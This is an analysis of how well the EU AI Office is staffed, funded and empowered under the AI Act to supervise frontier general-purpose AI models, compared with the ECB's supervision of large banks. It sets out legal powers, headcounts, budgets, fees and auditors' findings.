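# Staff and Budgets for EU Oversight of Frontier AI, Compared with Bank Supervision

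## What continuous supervision means, and what the AI Act lets the AI Office do

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) on general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. These models can do many kinds of task, and companies can build them into many products. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the Commission has sole charge of these models, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The companies behind the models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the AI Office gained binding powers to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, ask for changes and open proceedings that may end in a fine.

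Using these powers takes staff, including some who can tell a sound safety test from a weak one. The AI Office needs enough of them to follow each developer through the year and check its claims. Otherwise, it can only read what the developers send in. Does it have enough staff today, and if not, what would it take to reach that level?

Large banks are the usual yardstick for close supervision because few private firms are supervised more closely. A bank lends for years with money that depositors can withdraw at short notice, its failure can bring down other banks, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of its loans from its published accounts. Some of these concerns also apply to AI. A developer knows far more about its model than outsiders do, and much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people. But banks report in a common unit, money, and their supervisors have agreed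 ratios for capital and liquidity, while there is no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. The comparison therefore works better for the effort and method of supervision than for its content.

### A large bank's year

In the euro area, ECB Banking Supervision, an arm of the European Central Bank, directly supervises the largest banks, which EU law calls significant institutions. Each has a joint supervisory team, a standing group of European Central Bank and national staff who work on that one bank. The banks pay for this supervision through a yearly fee.

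Each year's supervision starts with the bank's standard returns on its capital, losses, large exposures and liquidity, which it files mostly every quarter and in some cases every month. The team compares them with earlier returns and other banks' figures, and meets the bank's managers, risk officers and board members to ask about anything unusual. Supervisors call this desk work off-site supervision. Once a year the team draws on it to formally assess the bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity. The assessment leads to a decision that sets how much capital this particular bank must hold and often lists weaknesses it must fix.

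When the returns are not enough to answer a question, the supervisor orders an on-site inspection. Inspectors spend weeks or months at the bank reviewing individual loan files, examining computer systems and interviewing staff. They report their findings, and the bank then receives a list of measures with deadlines. The joint supervisory team checks whether the bank has carried out the measures on time. If it has not, the supervisor can impose binding requirements or penalties.

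Five elements of that routine would make sense for any firm whose failure could hurt outsiders, and together they make a usable test of continuous supervision:

- (a) regular data from the firm;
- (b) named staff who follow it all year;
- (c) examinations that the supervisor starts itself;
- (d) testing by the supervisor's own people or contractors;
- (e) checks that the firm remedied what the supervisor found.

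None of this has to happen every day. A bank may go a long time between inspections on a given subject, but someone is watching it in between and can call for an inspection.

Document review is much more limited. The supervisor reads what the firm submits and may ask follow-up questions, but the firm decides what to test and how to describe the result. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives attackers no meaningful help in breaking into computer networks. A careful reader can see whether the tests were suitable and whether the conclusion follows from them, but not whether the result would hold if someone gave the model better tools or more attempts. Someone other than the developer has to run the model to find that out.

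### Who has duties, and what they owe

*Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, quotes the definition of a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission applies the rules to any provider that places a model on the market in the Union, wherever the provider is established, so they also cover American developers.

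The heavier duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or if the Commission designates it. A provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). When it designates a model, the Commission can consider capability evaluations, the number of users, and the model's access to tools.

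Article 53 of the AI Act, in the Commission's published version of 27 July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date, covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must also inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. Providers have to send the technical documentation to the AI Office only "upon request", so a provider can comply for years without sending it.

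*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model against intruders. Under both articles, the provider is responsible for the testing. It has to send the AI Office only the incident reports without being asked, though a separate rule also requires it to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model.

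The Code of Practice of 2025 fills part of the gap. The code is voluntary, and providers may rely on it to show that they meet their duties. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to producing two documents. The first is a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses systemic risks, what level of risk it accepts and who inside the company is responsible. The second is a model report for each model, which covers test results, safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories give the AI Office the model report by about the time the model reaches the market. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

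This information is richer than anything the Act itself makes automatic, but it consists of prose and test results that the provider has chosen and written, unlike a quarterly return in a fixed format. It also depends on the provider's consent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, but Meta did not sign. A company outside the code has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

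### Monitoring, alerts and information requests

Article 89, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, is the general basis for supervision. Under it, the AI Office "may take the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply, including whether they keep to codes they have signed. Companies that build on a model can lodge complaints about its provider. The AI Office should also be able to investigate on its own initiative, following its monitoring, according to Recital 162, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble.

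Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. An alert needs a simple majority of them, or 31 experts, under the 2025 rules that SpringLex reproduces as *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The panel cannot demand documents directly from a provider and must ask the Commission to do so. Under the binding text, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to, although Recital 163 describes alerts as something that will "trigger follow-ups".

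The information request is the simplest tool. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to draw up, and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026.

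The safest reading of the AI Act is that it permits the AI Office to collect data regularly, much as supervisors do through banks' regular returns, but that the Office would have to set this up one request at a time and perhaps defend it in court. The duty to assess and mitigate risk never lapses, so neither does the need to assess compliance, and Article 91 does not limit how often the Commission may request information. The procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, even provide for "real or near real-time information" shared through a software interface, with the Commission defining the method and duration. But those rules govern how information is shared and do not by themselves oblige anyone to supply a feed. Article 91 is also framed as a power to make a single, reasoned request, and a provider might well object that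 a standing monthly request goes beyond what is "necessary".

### When the AI Office may test a model

Article 92 matters most for the difference between supervising and reading. After consulting the European AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, the AI Office may evaluate a model in two situations:

1. to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient";
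2. to investigate systemic risks at EU level of models with systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel".

Under the compliance route, the AI Office can evaluate a model only after it has gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. If this were the only route, the AI Office could evaluate models only when document review had failed.

Under the systemic-risk route, the AI Office can evaluate the most capable models without an alert from the panel and without first showing that the provider's documents fall short. The article names an alert "in particular" as an occasion for testing, which means that there can be others. Commentators tend to miss this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the power as available where information is insufficient or where the panel has issued an alert, which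 is narrower than the article's wording. A provider could still argue that "investigate" implies some concrete reason for concern, which would rule out routinely testing every new model. The text does not settle that. But since the Act's definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, a large jump in capability looks like reason enough.

The July regulation gives the Commission very broad access. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that define the model), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may inspect and change the state of the system during a test. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests, which matters because a developer that can read the test questions could prepare its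 model for them. These measures must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, and each request for access requires a decision that specifies the technical means and the time limit.

The testers do not have to be officials. The Commission can appoint independent experts from a standing list, use members of the Scientific Panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it can count against experienced testers, because much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that make them. Christoph already considers the pool of qualified evaluators very small.

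For general-purpose models, Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for on-site inspections, in which officials enter a firm, open its files and question its staff. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a new Article 75a does allow the AI Office to inspect premises and conduct interviews for some AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, where the same provider makes both the system and the underlying model. Many leading chatbots fit that description, so the AI Office may be able to enter a developer's offices to inspect the product, even though it could not do so to inspect the model.

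### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU). It can also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first of these measures does not cover Article 55, which sets out the duties specific to systemic risk. The AI Office can order mitigation measures only if an evaluation under Article 92 has "given rise to serious and substantiated concern". So if it reads a model report and finds the safeguards too weak, it must evaluate the model before it can order better ones. An office that could not test models or pay someone else to do so would be unable to order mitigation, even if its staff could assess the reports well.

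The Commission has other options. A provider may offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. The power to restrict or withdraw a model does not depend on an evaluation, though using it is a drastic response to a weak safeguard. The July regulation also allows interim measures in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage, on a prima facie finding of infringement. These measures can go as far as keeping a model off the market.

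Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. The same limit applies to providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no such tier.

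### What the law leaves to resources

| Part of the test | What the AI Act permits | What it requires of the AI Office | What the AI Office would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular data | Repeated information requests, possibly live data feeds | No reporting cycle | Analysts, common formats, secure systems |
| Named staff all year | Any arrangement the Commission chooses | Nothing | Enough permanent staff to assign |
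| Examinations it starts itself | Own-initiative investigations of documents and models | No minimum number | Investigators and lawyers |
| Its own testing | Model evaluations, with very deep access | No evaluation of any model | Evaluators or contractors, computing power |
| Checks on remedies | Binding commitments, fines, reopened cases | No follow-up schedule | Staff who know the earlier findings |

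Articles 89 to 93 of the AI Act do not require the AI Office to evaluate any models. The Commission's duties concern procedure: it must publish a list of models with systemic risk, give reasons for its requests and hear a provider before fining it. Bank supervisors have less choice. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires them to adopt an examination programme at least once a year and to update their assessment of the banks in it at least as often. A supervisor that skipped the yearly assessment of a large bank would break the law, even if it was short of staff.

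The European Commission has partly explained how it means to use this freedom. In a published answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. It has held such talks since 2025 and expects to intensify them. Regular talks between the same people would resemble the meetings bank supervisors hold with a bank over the year, and they may well get more out of engineers than a formal demand would. They also leave the provider considerable control over what it shows. Christoph argues for routinely sending information requests to all signatories of the Code from early on, because an office that waits for a visible failure will be supervising reactively.

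Formal action also takes a lot of staff time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to set out its preliminary findings, allow the provider at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and open its file to the provider's lawyers and technical experts. It must also protect business secrets, if necessary document by document. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, the agreed measures do not work or the risk changes significantly, but someone has to monitor the provider to notice this. In bank supervision, that is the job of the joint supervisory team, which knows what the bank promised and can check the latest quarterly figures against it. The AI Act neither provides for nor prohibits such teams, so the AI Office can set them up if it has enough staff.

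## The European Central Bank: people, money and time spent on each large bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised 112 "significant institutions" since 1 January 2026 (ECB, 2026). A bank qualifies once its assets pass €30 billion. Smaller banks can also qualify, for example if their assets exceed both €5 billion and a fifth of their country's GDP, as Revolut's European holding company did. The banks range from groups with more than a trillion euros in assets to nine that had €10 billion or less in 2025. National authorities supervise about 1,800 smaller banks, and the ECB only oversees that work.

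### How a joint supervisory team works

An ECB coordinator leads each joint supervisory team, and its national members work under local coordinators. The team's membership depends on where the bank operates. When the ECB began supervising Bulgaria's large banks in 2020, three belonged to Belgian, Greek and Italian groups that it already supervised, so Bulgarian supervisors joined the existing teams for those groups. DSK Bank got its own team because its parent is Hungarian and Hungary does not take part in the ECB's supervision.

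EU law obliges national authorities to make staff available for these teams, but the ECB and the authorities have to agree on how many. The ECB (2023) told the EU's auditors that it has no formal powers to make national authorities keep their staffing commitments. If an authority sends too few people, the ECB can do little more than complain to that authority's management.

Each team plans its year in advance. The ECB first sets priorities for all its banks and uses these to help choose banks for inspections and for horizontal reviews, which examine the same subject at several banks. The team then adds its own work, including the yearly assessment of the bank, administrative tasks such as checking that the bank still belongs on the list, and extra studies of anything particular to the bank, such as an unusual business model. The bank receives a simplified version of the plan by the end of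 the year. Teams for larger or riskier banks plan and carry out more activities.

Although the ECB has far more staff than most supervisors, even its teams for the largest banks do not examine everything every year. Since 2023 the ECB has spread parts of the yearly assessment over several years, and it lets supervisors concentrate on the most critical risks. In 2025 this multi-year approach covered 75% of the assessment's elements.

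Some of that time goes into making the banks' data usable. Banks have filed standard reports for more than a decade, but the ECB still finds errors in them, mainly because banks misread the requirements, use faulty software or make simple mistakes. Since June 2025 it has collected banks' explanations for any significant revision to their reports. Supervisors also send one-off data requests when a new risk appears, and the ECB keeps a database of these requests to limit the burden on banks.

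The measures supervisors issue after finding a weakness are either binding requirements or recommendations. Banks can now use an online portal to show they have carried out these measures. Supervisors close minor findings faster to spend more time on severe ones.

The ECB took more than 2,500 decisions on individual institutions in 2025. Of these, 48.8% concerned the suitability of people for senior posts at banks, and 4.0% came from the yearly assessment. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to vet company directors, so the office could do without some of the staff that a bank supervisor needs.

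### Inspectors, model specialists and horizontal units

Each on-site inspection covers one subject. The ECB launched 163 on-site inspections in 2025, including 40 on credit risk, 31 on internal governance and 22 on information technology. The credit risk inspections reached 35 banks, fewer than a third of those the ECB supervises directly, although bad loans are the most familiar cause of bank failure. At that pace, a bank's lending would be inspected about every three years, but the ECB chooses banks by risk, so some wait longer.

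The ECB also launched 77 internal model investigations. Large banks may use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and in these investigations specialists check whether the models meet the legal requirements. The average investigation produced 16 findings, almost half of them of high severity. These investigations are probably the closest equivalent in bank supervision to a model evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. Banks triggered more than 90% of the 2025 investigations by asking the ECB to approve a new or changed model, and the ECB initiated around 5%. AI providers, however, do not need approval before they release or update a model, so the AI Office has to start each evaluation itself.

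On-site inspections and model investigations together accounted for almost 63% of the new measures in 2025. This suggests that a supervisor who only read the banks' returns would miss a large share of what the ECB now finds. The teams' desk analysis also contributes to these findings, because it helps decide where inspectors go.

For desk-based supervision, the ECB assigns banks to three directorates general (its main departments) by business model, according to The Brussels Times' *New ECB supervision head appointed amid shifting focus on smaller banks* (2026). One covers systemic and international banks, another covers universal and diversified institutions, and the third covers specialised institutions and smaller banks. Another directorate general handles horizontal supervision, according to Banco de España's *ECB appoints three Directors General for banking supervision*. Since 2022,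 a separate unit has compared the scores that teams give their banks, which can help show whether a team has become too lenient after following the same bank for years.

The ECB also tests banks directly. In 2025, 96 banks took part in stress tests, which estimate how much capital each would lose in a severe downturn. The ECB uses the results when it sets each bank's capital guidance. It also began threat-led penetration testing that year, in which testers attack a bank's systems as real intruders would. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act recently introduced this duty, and part of the 2025 rise in staff costs came from posts created for that law.

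### The 2025 accounts

ECB Banking Supervision spent €689.8 million in 2025, or 98.0% of its planned budget. Direct supervision of significant institutions took €346.3 million, mainly for joint supervisory teams and on-site inspections. Horizontal and specialised work took another €327.3 million, and oversight of how national authorities supervise smaller banks took €16.2 million. The ECB also breaks down the same total by activity:

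| Activity | 2024 (€ million) | 2025 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site supervision | 272.0 | 258.0 |
| Policy, advice and regulation | 185.0 | 191.7 |
| On-site inspections | 84.1 | 104.5 |
| Supervisory Board, its secretariat and supervisory law | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Supervisory statistics | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| Tasks concerning the stability of the whole financial system | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| Crisis management | 0.8 | 1.5 |
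| **Total** | **680.6** | **689.8** |

The apparent shift in spending from off-site supervision to on-site inspections is mostly an accounting change. In 2025 the ECB reclassified €16.7 million of off-site costs as on-site, and without that change on-site spending would have risen by less than €4 million. The ECB also spends more than €50 million a year on supervisory statistics, even with data formats shared across the industry, which gives some idea of what regular data costs.

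Overhead accounts for €264.6 million, or 38% of the total. It covers services that the supervisors share with the ECB's central banking side, such as buildings, personnel, general IT, legal advice and translation. A fair comparison with another authority has to include overhead for both or for neither. The ECB also spent €37.1 million on consultants for core supervisory tasks, €5.0 million less than in 2024. It hires them for specialised expertise and at peak times.

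The ceiling for 2026 is €706.7 million, only €2.9 million above the 2025 plan. The ECB expects to use nearly all of it and acknowledges that this leaves less flexibility for unexpected events during the year.

### Who pays

Every bank in the participating countries pays the supervisory fee, including those under national supervision, but significant institutions pay almost all of it. They owed €659.1 million of the €690.0 million total for 2025, according to the ECB's *Total annual fees*. The ECB bills its actual costs after the year ends, so the 2025 fee was due in the second quarter of 2026.

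Each bank's fee has a minimum part and a variable part. By the method in the ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?*, significant institutions split 10% of their category's total equally, except that those with assets of €10 billion or less pay half the normal minimum. The rest depends on a bank's share of total assets and of total risk exposure, a measure that gives riskier assets more weight. For 2025, with 113 fee payers in the category, the sums work out roughly as follows:

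- The normal minimum is 10% of €659.1 million divided by 113, or about €583,000. The nine smallest banks pay about €292,000.
- After these minimum payments, about €596 million remains for the variable part.
- A very large group with 8% of both assets and risk exposure (about €2 trillion and €630 billion) pays €47.7 million plus the minimum, or about €48 million.
- A small significant institution with €10 billion in assets and a proportionate risk exposure pays about €240,000 plus the reduced minimum, or a little over €0.5 million.

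The very large group has 200 times the assets of the small bank but pays about 90 times as much, because part of the fee is fixed.

The fee is a small expense for banks, equal to 0.19% of administrative expenses and depreciation at significant institutions and 0.04% at smaller banks. The ECB accounts for penalties separately (€28.5 million in 2025) and does not deduct them from the fee, so fining more banks would not lower the fee for the others.

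Because banks pay fees for their supervision, the supervisor does not have to compete for money in the EU's general budget. That will appeal to anyone who wants AI providers to pay for their own supervision, but fees alone do not guarantee enough staff. The ECB's Governing Council, which includes the governors of the euro area's national central banks, still decides the supervisor's budget and number of posts. It has deliberately limited both, even though the banks would have paid for more.

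### How many people

By a rough estimate from the accounts, ECB Banking Supervision has about 1,400 to 1,700 full-time equivalent staff, excluding people in shared services who work partly for the supervisors. Without shared services and consultants, about €388 million remains for supervisory staff, dedicated software, travel, training and similar costs. The estimate assumes that four-fifths of this pays for staff and that each full-time equivalent costs €180,000 to €220,000, including pension and benefits.

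Direct supervision of significant institutions cost about €242 million, excluding on-site inspections. If a joint supervisory team member costs as much as the average supervisor, including overheads, that would pay for about 500 to 600 ECB staff, or four or five per bank. National authorities also provide staff, and if they provide two for every ECB member, an average team would have about 15 people.

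Team sizes vary widely around the average. If team size followed the fee exactly, the very large group in the example above would have more than 120 people and the small bank only one or two. Real teams must differ less than that, since even a small bank needs a coordinator, a few analysts and someone from the national authority. A reasonable guess is five or six people for a small significant institution and about 60 for one of the largest groups, though the figure for the largest groups could easily be off by 20 in either direction.

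The ECB's budget does not pay the national members of the joint supervisory teams or the national staff who carry out most on-site work. In 2023 the ECB put its own share of staffing for on-site activities at only about 7%. The 240 inspections and model investigations of 2025 would have used 300 full-time equivalents if each took five people three months, or 960 if each took eight people six months. At the 2023 share, national authorities would have supplied about 280 to 890 of these. Adding the 1,000 to 1,200 national members of the joint supervisory teams gives a total of about 1,300 to 2,100 full-time equivalents from national authorities.

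These figures are consistent with the one published number that covers both the ECB and the national authorities, the 6,500 active users of the supervisors' shared intranet in 2023. That count presumably includes many people who deal only with smaller banks or take part occasionally. Supervising significant institutions therefore probably takes at least as much national staff time as ECB staff time, perhaps considerably more, and any cost per bank calculated from the ECB's accounts alone is too low.

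### What the auditors and the IMF found

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, reported on the supervisor's set-up in 2016, its crisis management in 2018 and its handling of credit risk in 2023. The 2023 report probably rests on the best evidence. A member of the Court told Il Sole 24 Ore that getting information from the ECB had been harder at the time of the 2018 report, before the two institutions signed a memorandum in 2019.

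By March 2023 the ECB had still not fully solved a shortage of staff from national authorities that the auditors had raised in 2016. In its reply, the ECB said the shortfall had declined since 2016 but that national authorities still supplied 4% fewer people than they had committed to for 2019. It was addressing this through talks and, where necessary, higher-level meetings. It saw no need to change the rules, since the system rests on good-faith cooperation. It also acknowledged that national laws may limit staffing in ways that do not match the banks' risks.

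Supervisors can record their skills, languages and past experience in profiles on the shared intranet, but most users had not yet set up a profile. The profiles would help a team find, for example, an expert in shipping loans in another country.

The European Court of Auditors' 2023 report *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* covers the 2021 supervisory cycle and a sample of 10 banks with many bad loans. The auditors found supervisors too lenient with the riskiest banks and too slow to decide on capital, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). They also found that nine of 22 national supervisors fell short in staffing the joint supervisory teams.

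Staff shortages were worse in on-site work. In 2021 the ECB could not find staff for 10% of the investigations it had prioritised in one category and 26% in another. The ECB was well funded and had full legal powers, but it still left a sizeable part of its programme undone for lack of people. It partly fixed the shortage by creating posts to replace consultants.

The auditors and the ECB disagreed most sharply about who decides on staff numbers. The ECB had resolved to hold its supervisory headcount steady from 2023, as it had earlier done for its central banking staff. The auditors questioned whether this was compatible with the supervisor's independence, but the ECB rejected their recommendation on the point. It argued that supervisors can still request posts for new or substantially larger tasks, that the chair and vice-chair of the Supervisory Board have a say in the budget, and that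 a cap forces the institution to set priorities and spend the banks' fees carefully. It agreed, however, to review by mid-2024 whether it needed a more formal way to press national authorities that supply too few people.

The ECB's argument about new tasks has some merit, because the Governing Council approved posts for several of them. But a cap with exceptions for new tasks does little for a supervisor whose existing tasks are understaffed, and the investigations left unfilled in 2021 were existing tasks. Extra staff may not fix the separate problem of leniency towards weak banks. American studies of supervisors' working hours are better evidence on whether it would.

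In response to the complaint about slow decisions, the ECB accepted the recommendation to streamline the yearly assessment, and in 2025 it issued its decisions six weeks earlier than in previous years.

The IMF gave a more favourable overall verdict. *Detailed Assessment of Observance Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (Narain, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared euro area supervision with the international standard, following an IMF mission from November 2024 to February 2025. Banking supervision has "significantly strengthened" since the previous assessment, according to the summary in the IMF's *Euro Area* (2025). According to the ECB, the IMF also praised detailed horizontal reviews and intrusive on-site examinations on cyber risk. The ECB welcomed the conclusions and said it was working on the findings that concern it.

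Both assessments can be right, because the auditors examined a sample of troubled banks in a single cycle, while the IMF examined the whole system three years later. A supervisor can do well by international standards and still lack the staff for some of its planned inspections.

### Building up since 2014

The ECB had important advantages when it took over the supervision of large banks in November 2014. Staff from the national authorities, which had supervised these banks for decades, could join the new teams. The ECB could also recruit experienced people from elsewhere in Europe. For example, Jorgensen, who now heads one of its supervisory departments, had worked at the Danish supervisor and two Danish ministries, according to The Brussels Times. He joined the ECB in 2014 to run a division on supervisory policies.

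Even so, the ECB took eight years to reach the staffing it had planned for supervision. In 2019 the Governing Council adopted a plan that added supervisory resources each year from 2020 to 2022 and set a cap from 2023. Spending has continued to rise, from €577.5 million in 2021 to €689.8 million in 2025, an increase of 19% before adjusting for inflation.

On-site work took the ECB longest to bring in-house, and it finished only in 2025, eleven years after it began supervising banks. The auditors had recommended in several earlier reports that the ECB improve its own capacity for inspections, but for years it relied on national staff and consultants instead. For 2023, the Governing Council approved 43 permanent posts to take over consultants' work on inspections and model investigations, with six more to follow in 2024 and 16 people on loan from national central banks and international organisations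 in 2025. The ECB funded the change with money it had been paying consultants, so the fee did not rise.

The ECB now recruits few people from outside. It usually advertises vacancies internally first, except for entry-level posts, and in 2025 it hired 22 external candidates for longer-term supervisory positions. Where it lacks expertise, it mostly trains existing staff, concentrating in 2025 on outsourced IT, IT security and cyber risk.

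## The AI Office: headcount, technical expertise and budget

When the AI Office started in 2024, no national authority had a team of frontier AI supervisors to lend it, and AI companies wanted the specialists it needed. By late July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six units, a Commission official told Soares. About half of them worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. One of these, the AI Safety unit (A3), oversees models with systemic risk and had 38 people.

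### Counting the staff

The published totals differ mainly because they date from different months. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, put the total at more than 125 and reported a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. That would have made about 160, and the office was still 15 short in July 2026. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still showed "more than 125" in May 2026, which was probably out of date by then. Before the new powers took effect in August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

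Three headcounts for the AI Safety unit appeared within days of each other at the end of July. Soares gave 38, the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, gave 37, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the two enforcement units together, which fits 34 in compliance and 37 in safety. People may have joined or left between the counts, or some counts may have left out the head of unit or staff on loan.

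Virkkunen's "over 40" is harder to explain because it is both earlier and higher. Either several people left before the end of July or she used a broader definition. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says the New York Times again put the figure at "about 40" in late September.

| When | Whole office | AI Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | | Transformer |
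| May 2026 | over 125 | | European Commission |
| Before August 2026 | over 140 | over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Soares |
| Late July 2026 | | 37 | tportal |
| Late July 2026 | | 36 | The Next Web |
| Late September 2026 | | about 40 | Uuk |

A comparison with bank supervision depends much more on which of the 145 people one counts as supervisors than on whether the unit has 36 or 41.

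### How many of them supervise models

The AI Office both enforces the AI Act and promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. Four of its six units have names that suggest promotion or general policy work: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. Of the office's 145 staff, 73 work outside the two enforcement units, including its management and advisers. Their work includes a strategy to get more European companies to use AI and a programme for generative AI applications in 14 industrial sectors. Some of them may occasionally help the supervisors, but counting all 145 staff as supervisors would roughly double the ratio of supervisors to AI developers.

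The Regulation and Compliance unit (A2), which had 34 people in July, works only partly on models. The AI Act also covers AI systems such as chatbots or recruitment software, and the unit has to help national authorities apply the rules on those systems consistently. In a notice for legal officers, the European Commission (2026) listed compliance assessments and investigations in case teams, but also contacts with member states and work on secondary legislation, guidelines, codes and standards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office also drafted a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and that the Commission was seeking comments on it in November 2026. Such work takes up the time of lawyers who might otherwise be preparing cases against model providers.

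The AI Office has about 40 to 55 people supervising models, assuming that between none and half of the compliance unit works mainly on them. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI gave Soares a lower estimate of about 35 people working on enforcement, but she may have been counting the AI Safety unit alone.

### New tasks from the 2026 amendment

The AI Office took on more work in the same week that it gained its powers over models. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. It put the AI Office in charge of two groups of AI systems:

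1. systems that a company, or another company in its group, builds on its own general-purpose model;
2. systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this division of work. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists border control authorities and financial institutions among the exceptions that stay with national authorities.

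The first group can include products as large as ChatGPT. OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, so the AI Office now supervises both. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. Having one office supervise the model and the product has some benefit, because staff who test the model will learn something about how the chatbot behaves, and complaints about the chatbot may point to a fault in the model.

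The European Commission described the systems concerned as a "vast range" when it proposed the amendment, COM(2025) 836, in November 2025. The AI Office may have to examine these systems' documentation, training data and sometimes source code, supervise tests in real-world conditions, deal with serious incidents and complaints, and impose penalties. Some systems need an outside assessment before they can go on sale, and the AI Office is the assessor for those it oversees. It also has to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new systems under supervision, which the Commission expects to start in 2028.

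Much of this work will come later, since the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. But the AI Office began enforcing the bans on harmful practices and the new labelling rules for chatbots and AI-generated content in August 2026. It also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The office needs staff to read these submissions, which may be its best source of unrequested information about providers.

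The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents, more than the whole AI Safety unit has for the world's most capable models. It planned to fill 15 of these by moving existing staff: five officials, five contract staff with legal or procedural experience, three people for the sandbox and two for computer systems and administration. The other 38 would be additional staff.

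In the same financial statement, the Commission wrote that existing staff were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", thus claiming to have enough people to supervise models but none to spare. It wrote this more than eight months before it could open a case against a model provider, so it had no experience of how much work a contested investigation would involve. Moving 15 people to other tasks would also leave gaps, because the Commission described its staff as fully occupied.

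### The 38 posts and the 40 contracts

On 30 July 2026, Soares reported that 38 additional posts for the AI Office were a proposal and still depended on the EU's budget for 2027. The next day, AP reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies, which readers could easily have taken to mean that 38 new supervisors were about to start work. The Commission's reason for wanting the posts, as quoted by Soares, matches the wording of the financial statement of November 2025, so the Commission had announced the same 38 posts for a second time.

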